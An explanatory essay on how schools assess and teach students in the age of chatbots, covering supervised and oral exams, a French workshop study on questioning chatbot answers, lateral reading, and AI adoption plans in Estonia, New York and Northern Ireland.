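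Students have a reason to outsource their homework when it counts for a large share of their grade. A school that shifts marks to supervised work removes that reason and gets a better idea of what students know.

The University of Sydney divides assessments into two kinds. Secured assessments, such as exams, oral questioning and practical tests, are supervised, and staff decide what help to allow. In open assessments, students may use AI, and staff concentrate on teaching them to use it well. The university reasons that a ban on AI in take-home essays mainly hurts students who obey it. But employers can learn little from a mark for open work about what a student can do alone, so the secured assessments have to cover everything a graduate must be able to do without help. The university doesn't seem to have published a comparison of what its students knew before and after it adopted this system.

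Supervised exams may not change how students study. Pupils in the Chinese county outsourced their homework even with entrance exams ahead of them. Short supervised tests every week might work better, because a student who had copied her homework would find out within days whether she had learned the material. The tests would also give students practice in recalling what they had studied.

Oral exams are harder to fake but take a lot of time. At 20 minutes per student, the length Schaffer uses at Cornell, one round takes 10 hours for a class of 30 and 100 hours for a course of 300. Ipeirotis and Rizakos avoided this problem at New York University by having a voice chatbot ask the questions and language models grade the answers, for less than a dollar per student. Many students found this more stressful than a written exam, though many also thought it tested whether they understood the material.

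Being nervous about an oral exam doesn't necessarily lower a student's marks. In *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly divided 99 biology students into two groups that answered the same questions aloud or in writing. Students tended to be more nervous about oral exams, but those who answered aloud got better marks, and the researchers found no sign that any particular group was at a disadvantage. However, a group of 99 would include very few students who know the answer but can't get it out because of a stammer or severe anxiety, so the average could hide their difficulties. Examiners can also help students unintentionally, which may explain some of the higher marks.

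Schools can also ask for records of how a student worked, such as earlier drafts, a document's editing history or the conversation with the chatbot. These records can start a useful discussion, but a student can produce a convincing editing history by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay, or hand in one conversation and withhold another.

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Who may get a lower mark than they deserve |
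|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | What a student can write without a chatbot | Rooms, supervisors and lesson time | Slow writers, and students who struggle to write by hand |
| Oral exam | Whether she can explain and defend her work | About 33 staff hours per 100 students, at 20 minutes each | Anxious students, and those with speech or hearing difficulties |
| Drafts and chat records | How the work developed, if the records are honest | Time to read them | Students who plan in their heads or on paper |

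Extra time, a computer without internet access or a choice of format can reduce some of these problems. Requiring everyone to use pen and paper would be a bad idea, because some students with disabilities can't write an exam without a device. Supervised writing also leaves little time for research and revision, which are much of what a long essay is meant to teach.

These changes are ways of measuring learning, and good evidence on whether they also increase it is hard to find. A university could test this by randomly assigning sections of a large course to either weekly supervised tests or graded homework, then giving everyone the same final exam.

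### Teaching students to question the answers

Students will use chatbots outside school whatever the rules are, so many schools want to teach them to do it critically. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how a language model produces text and why a fluent answer can still be wrong or incomplete. Each small group then got a goal and a prompt (the text a user types into a chatbot), predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and revised it if necessary.

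Two days later, the researchers gave 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out something important, and the pupils weren't told this. In an invented example, a pupil has to explain why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room, and the suggested prompt is "Why do things feel cold?" A careful pupil would rewrite the prompt, or notice that the answer doesn't mention metal or wood and ask again.

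| | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The large difference in follow-up questions suggests that two hours can change what pupils do when an answer isn't good enough. The difference in scores, about 0.3 SD, is less certain. Clerc and colleagues found it narrowly significant with a rank-based test, but comparing the two averages gives a plausible range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.4.

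The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so one class with a very good science teacher could have affected the result. About a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, and if those pupils were less keen, the workshop group would look better than it should.

Everyone had a chatbot during the test, so the experiment can't show whether the workshop made anybody less dependent. Clerc and colleagues say it doesn't show lasting learning either. The pupils mostly learned to notice when a question was missing something and to keep going when an answer was inadequate. Those skills are a useful part of reality-checking, but it also involves verifying facts in other sources, which the researchers didn't try to teach.

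Simply making pupils suspicious can backfire. Pupils without the workshop tended to do worse when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted one, presumably because their own version left something out. Workshop pupils who replaced good prompts did not do worse. In an earlier experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then solved maths puzzles with its advice, half of which was wrong. The text didn't significantly reduce how often they followed the wrong advice, but they ignored more of the right advice. The French workshop pupils had heard about the problem and also practised on real answers, which may be why they did better.

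This is not very promising for New York's lessons on AI. High-school students there will get two 45-minute modules a year on how AI works, privacy, bias and appropriate use in school, which is less time than the French workshop took. Hidalgo (2026) notes in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that the city announced no such modules for younger pupils, although the moratorium does not stop them from using chatbots at home.

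Schools will learn very little about whether such lessons work by asking pupils if they now feel more critical. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not predict how they behaved with the chatbot or how well they did. PISA's science scores, which showed no average benefit from such lessons, are also a poor measure of the skill the lessons are meant to teach.

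The best-known method for checking facts is lateral reading, which means leaving a website to find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched professional fact-checkers, historians and students judge unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon left each site to read laterally, while the historians and students tended to stay and study it. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time. In a field study published in 2022, Wineburg and colleagues gave high-school students six lessons in lateral reading. These students improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual lessons.

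A chatbot's answer is harder to check this way because it has no author or publisher to look up, so the student has to check its claims instead. If a chatbot gives 1839 as the date of a treaty, she can search for the treaty, open pages from two unrelated publishers and compare the dates. She should skip the AI-written summary above the search results, which might contain the same mistake. Checking every sentence would take longer than the homework, so she also has to decide which claims matter enough to check. Wineburg's lessons were about websites, so schools can't assume they would work equally well for chatbots.

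### Planned adoption

Some governments are bringing AI into schools. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to expand grants for AI training and classroom resources, according to Fortune. The Associated Press' *NYC, U.S. largest school system, bans AI for students through 8th grade* (2026) reports that at least 37 states have official guidance on AI that schools can draw on. Northern Ireland is starting with teachers and spending £10.7 million on secure AI tools and training for them, with head teachers first in June 2026. Pupils are less likely to become dependent on AI this way, because they still have to do the exercises themselves when a teacher plans the lesson with AI.

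Estonia has gone further than most countries in bringing chatbots into schools. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the state and private companies, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades. It offers them chatbots for learning and trains their teachers. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The organisers make almost the opposite argument to New York's. They say teenagers already use chatbots, mostly without guidance, so the state should give everyone the same access and teach them to use it well. Equal access also addresses the concern that poorer students might otherwise have to use worse tools.

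Estonia's programme doesn't seem to have published any results on what students can do without AI. The study that OpenAI announced with the University of Tartu and Stanford should help, but the programme offers AI to whole year groups at once, so the researchers may struggle to find similar students without it. Estonia planned to add vocational schools a year later, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare them with the schools that joined first, though the two kinds of school may be too different for a fair comparison.

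A good result in Estonia might not carry over to other countries, because Estonian students were already among the strongest in PISA and the programme trains teachers first instead of only handing out accounts. A bad result would be easier to interpret. If students came to depend on chatbots even with trained teachers and a national plan, countries that give students no guidance would be unlikely to do better.
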